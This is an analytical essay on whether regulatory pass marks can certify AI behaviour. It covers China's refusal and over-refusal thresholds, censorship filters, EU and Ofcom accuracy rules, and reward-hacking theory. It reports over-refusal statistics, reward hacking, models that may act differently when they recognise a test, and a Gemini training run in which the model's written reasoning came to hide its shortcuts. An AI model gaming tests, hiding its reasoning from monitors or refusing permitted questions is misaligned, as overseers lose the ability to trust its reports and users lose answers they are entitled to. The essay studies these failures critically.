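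### How much fits inside 5 percent

The limit on over-refusal applies to the average over a question bank, so a provider can refuse every question on one subject and still pass. A provider that refused only the 20 questions about China's political system in a bank of 500 should-answer questions would have a refusal rate of 4 percent. If tested on a random sample of 300 of those questions, it would pass about 95 percent of the time.

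A larger bank allows even more, because the minimum for each subject is a fixed number of questions, not a share of the bank. With 5,000 questions, a provider could include 20 on each of the 13 subjects, fill the rest of the bank with easy questions and refuse everything on 12 of the subjects. Its refusal rate would be 240 ÷ 5,000 = 4.8 percent. An official who read the bank would probably notice, and the regulator's own test might expose the ban, but the provider would still meet the published pass mark. A separate limit for each subject would expose the ban, though 20 questions are too few to measure a 5 percent rate reliably.

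Concentrated refusals of this kind occur in practice. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers on purely financial questions. The models refused in only 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08 percent), but all three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by President Xi Jinping. The low average would be of little use to an analyst who covers that company.

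The standard also makes it easy to train for the test. One way it suggests to improve a model's safety is to build a bank of questions that provoke risky output, optimize the model on them and test again. This is ordinary safety engineering, and it may well improve the model's responses to similar questions. But the standard doesn't require developers to keep the training questions separate from the test questions, so a high score may reflect memorized refusals. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ from the old ones in more than wording.

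A Fudan University test that McMorrow and Hu reported in 2024 shows how much the choice of questions matters. On difficult questions about "core socialist values", ByteDance's chatbot ranked first among the models tested, with a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7.1 percent. ByteDance already had government approval for its public chatbot. Fudan used its own questions and possibly its own criteria, so 66.4 percent does not count as failing the 90 percent rule, but it suggests that a provider's own question bank can be much easier.

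### Filters around the model

Many refusals come from a filter outside the model. Huan Li, who was building a chatbot, told McMorrow and Hu that developers add this layer because they struggle to control what a language model writes. It sorts answers into categories in real time, much as a spam filter sorts email, and replaces any that fall in a sensitive category. When the reporters asked a chatbot from the start-up 01.AI about human rights and Xi's leadership, it gave a nuanced answer that mentioned critics, but an apology soon replaced it.

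In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) traced these layers by reading the data that five chatbot services sent to the user's computer. In March 2025 they asked 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each. When asked in English who leads China, Alibaba's Qwen named Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a content warning.

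| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 78% |
| Kimi | 117 | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37% |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 6% |

Ablove and colleagues chose the questions to trigger censorship, so these shares cannot be compared with the 5 percent limit. The shares also exclude refusals written by the model itself, so Doubao may be less open than it looks. Still, the services operated under the same national rules, and one blocked 13 times as many questions as another.

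The filters were also inconsistent. When a service blocked a question before answering, it nearly always did so on all five tries. But of 349 questions that services blocked after starting to answer, only 29 were blocked that way every time. A tester who asks each question once could record an answer that the next user would not get.

Whether an assessor tests the model or the service therefore affects the result. The Standardization Administration of China defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. Under that definition, a filter that deletes risky answers should not help a company reach 90 percent, but the public uses the service with its filters on. In the financial study, Moonshot's own service for its Kimi K2.6 model refused 20 questions, including six about the games company Nintendo that had no political content. The same model answered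 all 20 when the researchers reached it through another company.

A developer in Shanghai described a more deliberate difference to McMorrow and Hu. Models have to respond during official testing, the developer said, but "once they go live, no one is watching", and some companies then ban all questions about Xi. If that is accurate, the 5 percent limit constrains those companies only during the test. One anonymous account can't show how common this is, but it fits the incentives. Once a chatbot is on the market, the company risks punishment if it gives a forbidden answer and much less if it refuses a permitted question. In a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator publicized companies that had strengthened their filtering, according to Pan and Xu.

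### What Chinese models refuse

On general material, Chinese models don't refuse unusually often. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on content from Wikipedia articles between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the time in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, compared with 3.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1.2 percent for GPT-5. All three models would meet a 5 percent limit on such material.

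Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while none of the other five refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which would be hard to explain if the models from China were simply less capable or more cautious in general.

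In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the pattern behind the refusals by writing requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changing only the place, for example from Beijing and Shanghai to Washington and Atlanta. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request set in China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even when the organizing supported the government. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media similarly tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

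The same study shows that comparing overall refusal rates can establish little. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But with only four models from each country, shuffling the country labels at random would produce a difference at least that large 24 percent of the time. Leaving out two of the American models also eliminated the difference. The comparison of Beijing with Washington is much more convincing because each model serves as its own control.

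### The numbers or the law

Most of this behavior probably comes from Chinese censorship law, not from the percentages. Two of the models that Pan and Xu tested, from Baidu and BaiChuan, date from 2023, before TC260 settled on its numbers. They already refused 32 and 60 percent of the questions, so companies did not need a 95 percent target to start making their models refuse. DeepSeek, tested in 2025, refused about 36 percent, but three models are too few to reveal a trend.

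The fourth Chinese model, ChatGLM, came out before the law on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused only 10 percent. That suggests the law was a cause of the refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot establish that regulation caused them. Training data are another possible cause, because decades of censorship have removed some subjects from the Chinese internet.

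The pattern Liu and colleagues found also comes from the list of forbidden subjects. Organizing a rally in Beijing would be just as sensitive if the marks were 85 and 15 percent instead of 95 and 5.

The percentages should have a narrower effect. A company that used to refuse anything doubtful now has to answer questions about Chinese history and politics, at least during the test, so it needs acceptable answers. The engineers who spoke to the Financial Times described having to work out how a chatbot should respond when someone asks whether China has human rights. They could have blocked the question if the test had set only a minimum refusal rate.

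A researcher could measure this effect by comparing refusals on the 13 subjects in the should-answer bank with refusals on equally sensitive subjects outside it, before and after February 2024. If the limit works, refusals should have fallen more on the 13 subjects. A general fall in refusals would be much weaker evidence, because OpenAI's newer model also refused less than its older one on the Wikipedia material, even though OpenAI had no Chinese limit to meet.

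### Voluntary grades and published rates

Elsewhere, developers mostly face voluntary tests. The industry consortium MLCommons released one called AILuminate in December 2024. It grades chatbots on how often their answers break its safety rules, mostly relative to a reference system built from small open models.

| Grade | Rate of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |
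| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers |

A scale with several grades gives developers more reason to keep improving than a single pass mark does, though each cutoff is also a new threshold to target. None of the systems MLCommons graded at launch received a grade of Excellent. On 12,000 hidden prompts, that grade allows fewer than 12 violating answers, whereas a 90 percent rule would allow 1,200. This comparison is rough because the prompts and the definitions of a bad answer differ.

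AILuminate has no opposing limit on refusals. A refusal breaks none of its safety rules, so a chatbot that refused everything would earn the top grade. This is less dangerous in a voluntary scheme, because customers would abandon such a chatbot, but they may not notice one that refuses a few percent more requests than it should.

Some developers publish both kinds of rate themselves. In its 2025 safety report, or system card, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model responded harmlessly to more than 99 percent of requests that violated the company's policies and refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests. Those figures are well inside the Chinese limits, but Anthropic chose the questions, and its first figure counts harmless responses, whereas the Chinese test counts refusals.

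### Judging the answer instead of the refusal

Scoring a model by its refusal rate means classing each question as one it should either answer or decline, but many questions call for a partial answer. A person who asks how a poison works may be a nurse, a novelist or someone planning a murder. A good answer might explain the symptoms and treatment but leave out the lethal dose and how to obtain the poison.

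In August 2025, OpenAI researchers described a training method for such cases in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, and the company used it for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. The new method judges the output. It gives each answer a score for safety and a score for helpfulness, and multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

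An answer with a safety score of zero receives no reward, however helpful it is. Among safe answers, a bare refusal receives little reward, but a partial answer can receive a good deal. OpenAI reported that the method made its models both safer and more helpful, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

A refusal-rate pass mark can penalize this improvement. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the should-refuse questions and gives harmless, useful answers to the other 10 percent. It fails the 95 percent test unless the assessor counts those answers as refusals. A developer that has to pass would train the model to refuse those questions too.

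Judging the output also requires someone who knows what a good answer is, whereas checking the 5 percent limit only requires counting refusals, so an evasive or false reply to a should-answer question still counts as an answer. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the models from outside China.

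This kind of answer may be replacing refusals. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, mostly on politically sensitive images. It counted refusals separately from "state-aligned" answers, which promote the Chinese government's account of a subject, for example by calling the column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 a military parade.

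| Model | Refusals | State-aligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Counting only refusals makes the two newest models look more open than the oldest. But users who get a state-aligned answer, such as one about a parade, may not know that something is missing, as they would with a refusal. A detector that searched for typical refusal phrases caught 73 percent of the refusals but less than 5 percent of the state-aligned answers.

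The pass marks give developers a reason to move in this direction, since a fluent official answer helps a model stay within the 5 percent limit and is unlikely to count as one of the 31 risks. The list does include "false and harmful information", but a Chinese assessor is unlikely to apply that to the government's own account. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the pass marks caused the change. The four models also differ in size and design, and they are small downloadable models, not the public services the standard covers. Even human experts often disagreed about which answers were state-aligned. The true rates may be higher, however, because the AI judges that produced these figures missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified.

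Even with better grading of answers, the regulator's choice of what to ban would remain a problem. A company that trained only for the test would have the same 95 percent refusal rate whether the should-refuse bank contained requests for nerve agent recipes or questions about banned politics. In the first case, it would put the public at risk. In the second, it might leave its users better informed than a company that faithfully carried out the regulator's wishes.

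## Robustness and accuracy: why some regulators set no number

China's standard has no pass mark for accuracy. The European Union set none for the accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI systems, and Britain set none for online age-checking software. The British decision started a long public argument, in which the companies that sell age checks asked the regulator to set a minimum.

### What a robustness score measures

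The most precise definition of robustness comes from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. The tester picks a radius *ε*, the largest change allowed to any color value in the image. A classifier *f* gets credit for an image *x* with the correct label *y* only if

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every alteration *δ* with |*δ*<sub>*j*</sub>| ≤ *ε*

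where *δ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the change to the *j*th color value. The share of test images that earn credit is the accuracy under bounded perturbation.

For years, researchers working with small color photographs mostly used a radius of 8/255, which lets an attacker raise or lower each color value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 percent of the range. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values and up to 17<sup>3072</sup> altered versions within the radius, a number with 3,780 digits. Nobody can try them all, so the tester runs an attack that searches for a version the classifier gets wrong. If the attack finds none, the tester counts the image as correctly classified, although a better attack might have found one. The measured score can therefore be higher than the true score but not lower.

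In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry, Makelov and colleagues tested an ordinary network that labeled 95.2 percent of unaltered photographs correctly. When an attack changed pixel values by up to 8/255 of their range, it got 3.5 percent right. A second network, trained on altered images, scored 87.3 percent on unaltered photographs, 56.1 percent against a quick attack and 45.8 percent against a more thorough one. If the pass mark under attack had been 50 percent, the second network would have passed or failed depending on which of the two attacks the tester used.

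A score at one radius is also a poor guide to scores at other radii. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits that stayed accurate up to the radius used in its training and became much less accurate just beyond it. Suppose classifier A scores 60 percent at 8/255 and 20 percent at 12/255, while classifier B scores 55 and 45 percent. A pass mark of 58 percent at 8/255 would approve A and reject B, though B is far more accurate under slightly larger changes. The test also leaves out other kinds of change. Tilting a photograph or putting a sticker on a road sign alters some color values by much more than 8, so a developer could neglect both and keep its score, much as some carmakers neglected the passenger's side in crash tests.

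Defenses that score well on fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports this for 12 published defenses of language models. A robustness certificate can therefore become misleading as attackers learn new methods, even if the product stays the same.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, but sets no numerical values. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the provider must take suitable measures against deliberate attacks.

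The Act requires numbers but lets the provider choose them. Under Article 9, providers must test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The provider of an exam-grading tool might decide in advance that the tool must agree with experienced teachers on 90 percent of essays. But a provider that expects 85 percent agreement can set the threshold at 84. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider also assesses its own compliance, so an outsider may not question that threshold until something goes wrong.

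Harmonized standards could supply the missing numbers. Authorities presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows such a standard, so a number in one would work much like a pass mark. Companies could still show compliance in other ways. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on accuracy, including, where justified, ways to measure it against suitably defined levels. That request allows the standards to set numbers for particular kinds of system. A single number for all systems would make little sense, because an error rate that is tolerable in an essay grader could be disastrous in software that controls a safety device.

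The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, which was one reason the EU postponed the rules. The 2026 amendments moved the date Article 15 starts to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 as the date for AI in products that already need safety approval. Until the article applies, nobody will know how strictly authorities read "appropriate".

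### Ofcom's four criteria

Britain's rules on age checks are already in force. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography sites to use checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is under 18, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, had to explain what "highly effective" means. Some checks compare a face with an identity document. Others use AI to estimate age from a face or infer it from what a user does on a platform.

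Ofcom's January 2025 statement, *Age Assurance and Children's Access*, sets four criteria for age-check methods. Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age in the laboratory, and robustness is how well it does so in real or unexpected conditions. Reliability means its results are reproducible and rest on trustworthy evidence, and fairness means it avoids biased outcomes. Ofcom also lists methods it considers capable of being highly effective and rules out others, such as asking users to state their own age.

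Ofcom decided that numerical thresholds would not be appropriate "at this time" because it wanted rules flexible enough to cover different technologies and future methods. It said it might add numbers later, depending on progress in testing methods and industry standards, and on independent evidence of how well the products perform. Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness* reports that an Ofcom official repeated soon afterward that thresholds "may play a role" over time.

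Another reason Ofcom gave for leaving the judgment to each site is that results depend on both the method and how the site sets it up. A vendor's face scan may do well in the laboratory but badly on a site that has switched off liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph.

Some companies found this too loose. Ofcom reported that iProov, a face-verification company, considered Ofcom's promise to review the methods too vague to have any effect because it had no timetable. By law, Ofcom must also consider whether companies can tell how to comply.

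### The industry's case for 95 percent

The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, told Ofcom that without a clear definition the industry would have to write its own, through standards and certification schemes. It later suggested figures based on the technical standard IEEE 2089.1. According to Biometric Update's *AVPA says OSA launch successful but regulation deployments need refining*, the association wanted checks to stop 95 percent of children up to 24 months below the age limit (roughly 16- and 17-year-olds, if the limit is 18) and 99 percent of those 25 to 48 months below it (roughly 14- and 15-year-olds).

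The association said a requirement that is not explicit may confuse its members' clients. It also has a commercial interest, since a minimum that its members' products can meet would help them compete with cheaper rivals. Google, which had an opposing interest, wanted Ofcom to accept age inference and asked for "a reasonable level of accuracy" instead of a specific range.

The association at least chose a sensible metric. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which certifies age checks, gave Ofcom a formula for overall accuracy, the share of all users whom a check puts on the correct side of the limit. Suppose 900 adults and 100 children visit a site, and its check admits every adult and half the children. The overall accuracy is

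(900 + 50) / 1,000 = 95%

although half the children got in. A check that admitted everyone would score 90 percent. The association's metric avoids this problem by counting only children.

But a minimum that counts only children has the same weakness as a minimum refusal rate, because a site can meet it by turning everyone away. Few sites would go that far, since they need visitors, but they could still reject many people who are old enough.

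### What the minimum would do to a face scan

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, puts the average error of face scans at 3.08 years, a figure from NIST, the US standards institute. If errors are normally distributed, with no bias toward older or younger estimates, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years. On a platform with an age limit of 16, a child who has just turned 15 would get past the scan 40 percent of the time.

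The usual remedy is a challenge age, a higher age that someone's scan result must reach for them to be admitted without a further check. Like the face-match threshold in British police software, the challenge age trades one kind of error for another.

| Average error of the scan | Challenge age that stops 95% of children just turned 15 | People just turned 16 who pass the scan | People just turned 17 who pass the scan |
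|---|---|---|---|
| 3.08 years | 21.4 | 8% | 13% |
| 1.54 years | 18.2 | 13% | 27% |

With today's average error, a platform could reach 95 percent only by sending most 16- and 17-year-olds to a second check, which usually requires an identity document. The error may be smaller for teenagers than for people in general, which would make the figures less severe.

The second row shows how a platform can meet a fixed pass mark without using better technology to keep out more children. If the average error halved and the platform kept its challenge age at 21.4, only about one in 2,000 children who had just turned 15 would get past the scan. But a platform that only had to stop 95 percent could lower the challenge age to 18.2 and let through as many of these children as before. Older teenagers would benefit, because fewer of them would need documents.

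### The first results

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) mostly covers the first six months after the main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. In that time, 32 services completed more than 69 million age checks, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. All of the ten most popular pornography sites in Britain and most of the top 100 had introduced checks.

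These figures show that a legal duty without a number can quickly change what companies do. They are weaker evidence about whether the checks work. Ofcom found that few children seemed to be getting around the checks, but cautioned that some may not have admitted it. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks, and some of these services gained visitors while their competitors lost them. A minimum accuracy would not have helped there, because those services were ignoring the simpler requirement to have checks.

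Other findings do support the call for more precision. Some services had skipped important steps in Ofcom's guidance, such as liveness detection or a challenge age. Some of the social media services most popular with children still relied on their own age inference systems, which Ofcom had not listed as capable of being highly effective. In some cases, these systems may have failed to identify large numbers of children. Greenberg, in *Ofcom*, reports that among children who were asked to prove their age, the share who faced a highly effective check rose from 25 to 43 percent between July 2025 and January 2026, so more than half still faced only weaker checks.

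Ofcom told services that rely on age inference that they had to replace it or add another method unless they could show with reliable evidence that it was highly effective. That puts the burden of proof on the company. But without a numerical minimum, Ofcom and the company can agree that a system misses 15 percent of children and still disagree about whether that is good enough.

### The government asks for clarification

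In June 2026 the British government announced a ban on certain social media services for children under 16. The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, asked Ofcom for a rapid assessment of what "highly effective" means at that age. Biometric Update's *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what ‘highly effective age assurance’* described the request as a chance to set the statistical minimum that vendors had long wanted, and argued that safety standards for tires and chairs also contain numbers. But it noted that Kendall's letter mentioned neither benchmarks nor certification. She also asked Ofcom to avoid excluding people who are old enough but have no passport or driving license, and a minimum for stopping children would not address that concern.

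Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published on October 29, names four methods: matching a photo ID to a live image, digital identity services, age records held by banks, and facial age estimation. The website VPNLab reports in *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) that Ofcom judged them by the same four criteria as before. Published accounts of the assessment mention no minimum accuracy.

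Face scans can be wrong by several years around the age of 16, according to Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026), so Ofcom recommends a challenge age and a second check for anyone who seems close to the limit. About 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving license, but around 90 percent of that age group have a bank account, which gives many of them another way to prove their age.

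Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, defended leaving the choice of method to the platforms. She told the BBC that countries with strict rules for pornography sites had found that the rules did not work (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK social media ban*). The government plans to publish its first regulations before the end of 2026, and Ofcom will then consult on draft guidance (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*). The ban is due to start in spring 2027, so companies may have only a few months to adapt to the final wording.

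### Criteria or a number

Dawes's argument is a reason not to prescribe a method, but a minimum accuracy doesn't prescribe one. A site could stop 95 percent of children with a face scan, bank records or something not yet invented. Veridas, a biometrics company, made nearly this point when it told Ofcom that sites should have a wider choice of methods as long as they met minimum requirements. Ofcom's wish to stay neutral between technologies is therefore a weak reason to avoid numbers, and arguably a reason to prefer them to a list of approved methods.

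Its point about how sites set up their checks is much stronger. A laboratory score measures only the vendor's product, and the trade association itself complained that some sites turn down the safety settings on legitimate products. If a certificate for 95 percent were enough, a site could buy a certified face scan, lower the challenge age and still comply. Under the four criteria, Ofcom can object to the lower challenge age however well the product did in the laboratory. To get the same protection from a number, Ofcom would have to measure each site's live system, for example by sending test users of known age.

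Criteria also make it harder to aim for the minimum, since a company can't know exactly where the minimum is. A cautious company will do more than it needs to, while a less cautious one may bet that Ofcom won't object. The failures in the July report suggest that some companies took that bet or misunderstood the guidance.

The evidence that criteria slow down enforcement is mixed. In December 2025, less than a year after the first duties began, Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs 18 adult sites, £1 million over its age checks and a further £50,000, according to RPC's *Ofcom seeks evidence on age-assurance measures*. Harder cases take longer. In September 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub (Ofcom, 2026). The question is whether device-level age checks meet the standard, according to *Aylo's device-level age checks may not meet 'highly-effective' bar* (Burt,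 2026). Aylo put these checks into use before it could learn the answer. With a published minimum, it could have tested them first, though it might still have argued with Ofcom about whom to include in the test.

The risk that a number will become outdated depends on where the regulator puts it. Changing an act of Parliament can take years, but Ofcom can revise its own guidance after a consultation. A list of approved methods also becomes outdated, and Ofcom has already had to draw up a shorter one for the age of 16.

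A numerical pass mark is easier to justify for technical accuracy than for robustness. Faces don't change in response to a test, so a laboratory can test a face scan on people of known age and repeat the test as products improve. Ofcom could pair a minimum rate for stopping children with a maximum rate for turning away people who are old enough, as China does with refusals, and keep its other criteria for what a laboratory can't measure. But children who want to get past a check behave like the attackers who defeat AI defenses. When one trick stops working, they try another, and they tell their friends. Ofcom accepts that no method is completely robust against this, and it plans to publish a report within 12 months of the ban's start on how children get around it.

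## Whether any threshold scheme can establish alignment

An age check has one job, and a tester who knows people's real ages can count its mistakes. Alignment covers everything a system does, including what it does when nobody is checking, so no tester can count all the mistakes that matter. This difference is the basis of a general argument against using pass marks to certify alignment:

1. Any scheme of pass marks scores a finite number of tests.
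2. Developers optimize their systems for those scores.
3. Alignment concerns behavior in situations that nobody has tested, including rare ones in which a mistake would be very costly.
4. A capable model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

Therefore a system can pass every test without being aligned.

Whether a threshold scheme can establish alignment depends on what "establish" means. If it means proving beyond doubt, no scheme can do it, because the number of tests is finite, but by that standard nobody can establish that a vaccine or a bridge is safe either. Regulators usually ask only for good evidence that a product is safe enough for a particular use. Anyone who argues that pass marks can't provide even that has to show that a passing score is weak evidence.

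### A finite number of tests

Threshold schemes can only use a finite number of tests, but that alone is a weak objection to them. A pollster can learn a lot about millions of voters from 1,000 of them. Similarly, a tester who samples real use at random can put an upper limit on a system's average failure rate, for example by using the rule of three.

Most safety tests don't sample real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 sets of safety tests. Of these, 170 checked only for known risks, typically with fixed prompts, and 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already partly understood. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behavior. A regulator would learn little about unforeseen failures from a perfect score on all 170, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

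Instead of sampling, engineers can sometimes use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input. But the proof requires a specification, and nobody has written one for "does what its users intend".

### Optimizing part of what people want

Finite tests become a bigger problem once a developer optimizes for them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several qualities of the world that compete for limited resources, and a robot whose goal includes only some of those qualities. They prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that keeps pursuing any fixed, incomplete goal eventually makes the person worse off than at the start, and that the possible loss has no limit.

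Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue *A*, quality of engagement *B*, diversity of content *C* and the well-being of the community *D*. They want the highest total, but users' attention and screen space limit what is possible:

*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100

Suppose that no quality can fall below zero and that the system starts with *A* = 2, *B* = 3 and the other two at 6, for a total of 17. The best possible total is 20, with each quality at 5. If the designers reward only *A* + *B*, the system ends with *A* and *B* at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The total may rise toward 20 before it falls, so the early results can look excellent.

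A pass mark of *A* + *B* ≥ 10 would allow the best outcome, but a careless developer could also meet it with *C* and *D* at zero. A pass mark of 14 would do harm whatever the developer's intentions, because the highest total possible under it is 7 + 7 + 1 + 1 = 16, less than the 17 the system started with.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The robot has to keep optimizing indefinitely, whereas a developer can stop at a pass mark. Improving one quality must eventually worsen another, and at least one of the missing qualities must be able to fall so far that its loss outweighs every gain.

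Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that designers can avoid this problem in two ways. They can forbid the robot to change any quality its goal leaves out, or keep revising the goal to cover whatever matters most at the moment. In the example, rewarding *A* and *B* is right at first, because both are scarce, but becomes wrong once they overtake *C* and *D*. Revision works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

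That is a good argument for regulators to keep changing what they measure, beyond updating the questions each month as China's standard requires. But a regulator can only add a neglected quality to the test if it can see that quality getting worse, and with alignment the decline may be in conduct that nobody observes.

### How large the largest errors are

A metric can also cover the right goal but measure it with error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who showed that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur, calculated how selective a developer can afford to be. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps only those with the best scores. When very large errors are common enough, keeping a smaller share than roughly

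√(1/*ρ*² − 1)

can be counterproductive, where *ρ* is the correlation between score and goal across all the versions. With a correlation of 0.9, the developer shouldn't be pickier than keeping the top half. With 0.99, it can keep the top 14 percent. To safely keep the best one in 100, it needs a correlation of 0.99995, which is far more than anyone could expect from a safety test.

Other assumptions lead to much better results. If errors follow a normal distribution, the score loses its usefulness among the top versions extremely slowly. If exceptionally good versions are common enough compared with exceptionally large errors, the score becomes more reliable as the developer gets more selective. These results don't rule out pass marks in general, but a regulator rarely knows which case applies.

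Most of these proofs also assume that the size of the error does not depend on how good the system is. Systems that game their tests break that assumption, because the worst systems then have the largest errors in their favor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, in such a case, selecting for the score can make the expected outcome worse without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

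They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimated how strongly past content shapes a user's preferences. Across 100,000 settings, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the real goal. Yet the setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the real goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539 on that goal. The researchers don't regard this simple example as compelling evidence about real products. It does show that even when a measure correlates well with the real goal overall, the version a developer picks for its high score may serve that goal poorly.

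### When scores drive behavior

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, much as a teacher might drill pupils for a test and neglect their curiosity. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees to this problem, and proves that an optimized AI agent will put too little effort into any quality its evaluation doesn't cover. The paper presents this as unavoidable, whichever training method the developer uses.

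In their model, the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. If the evaluation covers a quality, the agent gives it the weight

*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*

where *w* is what the quality is worth to the developer and *r* is how strongly the evaluation rewards it. If the evaluation doesn't cover the quality, its weight is only (1 − *λ*)*w*. The number *λ* measures how far scores drive the agent's behavior, as opposed to the developer's real goals.

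In this example, two qualities are equally valuable, but the evaluation covers only one. The amount of each quality is the square root of the effort put into it. With 100 units of effort and *w* = *r* = 1, the results are as follows.

| *λ* | Effort on the covered quality | Effort on the other quality | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

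The loss is 5 percent in the second row and 23 percent in the third, so an "unavoidable" loss can be minor or serious. The agent in the first row fully shares the developer's goals and loses nothing. The proof excludes this case by assuming that *λ* is above zero. It therefore shows what happens if a system works partly for its score, but not whether training can produce a system that gives its score almost no weight. To estimate *λ*, Wang and Huang would compare an agent's behavior with and without evaluation, which is difficult if the model can recognize tests.

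They argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own test. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator who can run five tests per tool would cover 91 percent of these qualities with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100.

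A single test of the finished work might catch many of these interactions at once. Wang and Huang go too far when they reply that one score carries only one dimension of information, however sophisticated the grader. In their own model, the developer's goal is a single number, and an agent rewarded on exactly that number would divide its effort perfectly. The number of scores matters less than whether every important quality affects at least one of them.

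### A penalty on written reasoning

In a recent training run at Google, a safety metric improved while the behavior behind it got worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

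| | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related wording in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the second row track real shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A regulator whose pass mark limited how often a model talked about shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement.

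The amount of shortcut-related wording stayed about the same in a similar run without visible reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any product. The penalty also applied throughout training, while a regulator's single test of a finished model puts much less pressure on it. The pressure would build up if the company trained each new model to pass. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and regulators would be wise to avoid pass marks that push companies to start doing so.

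### From minor cheating to serious harm

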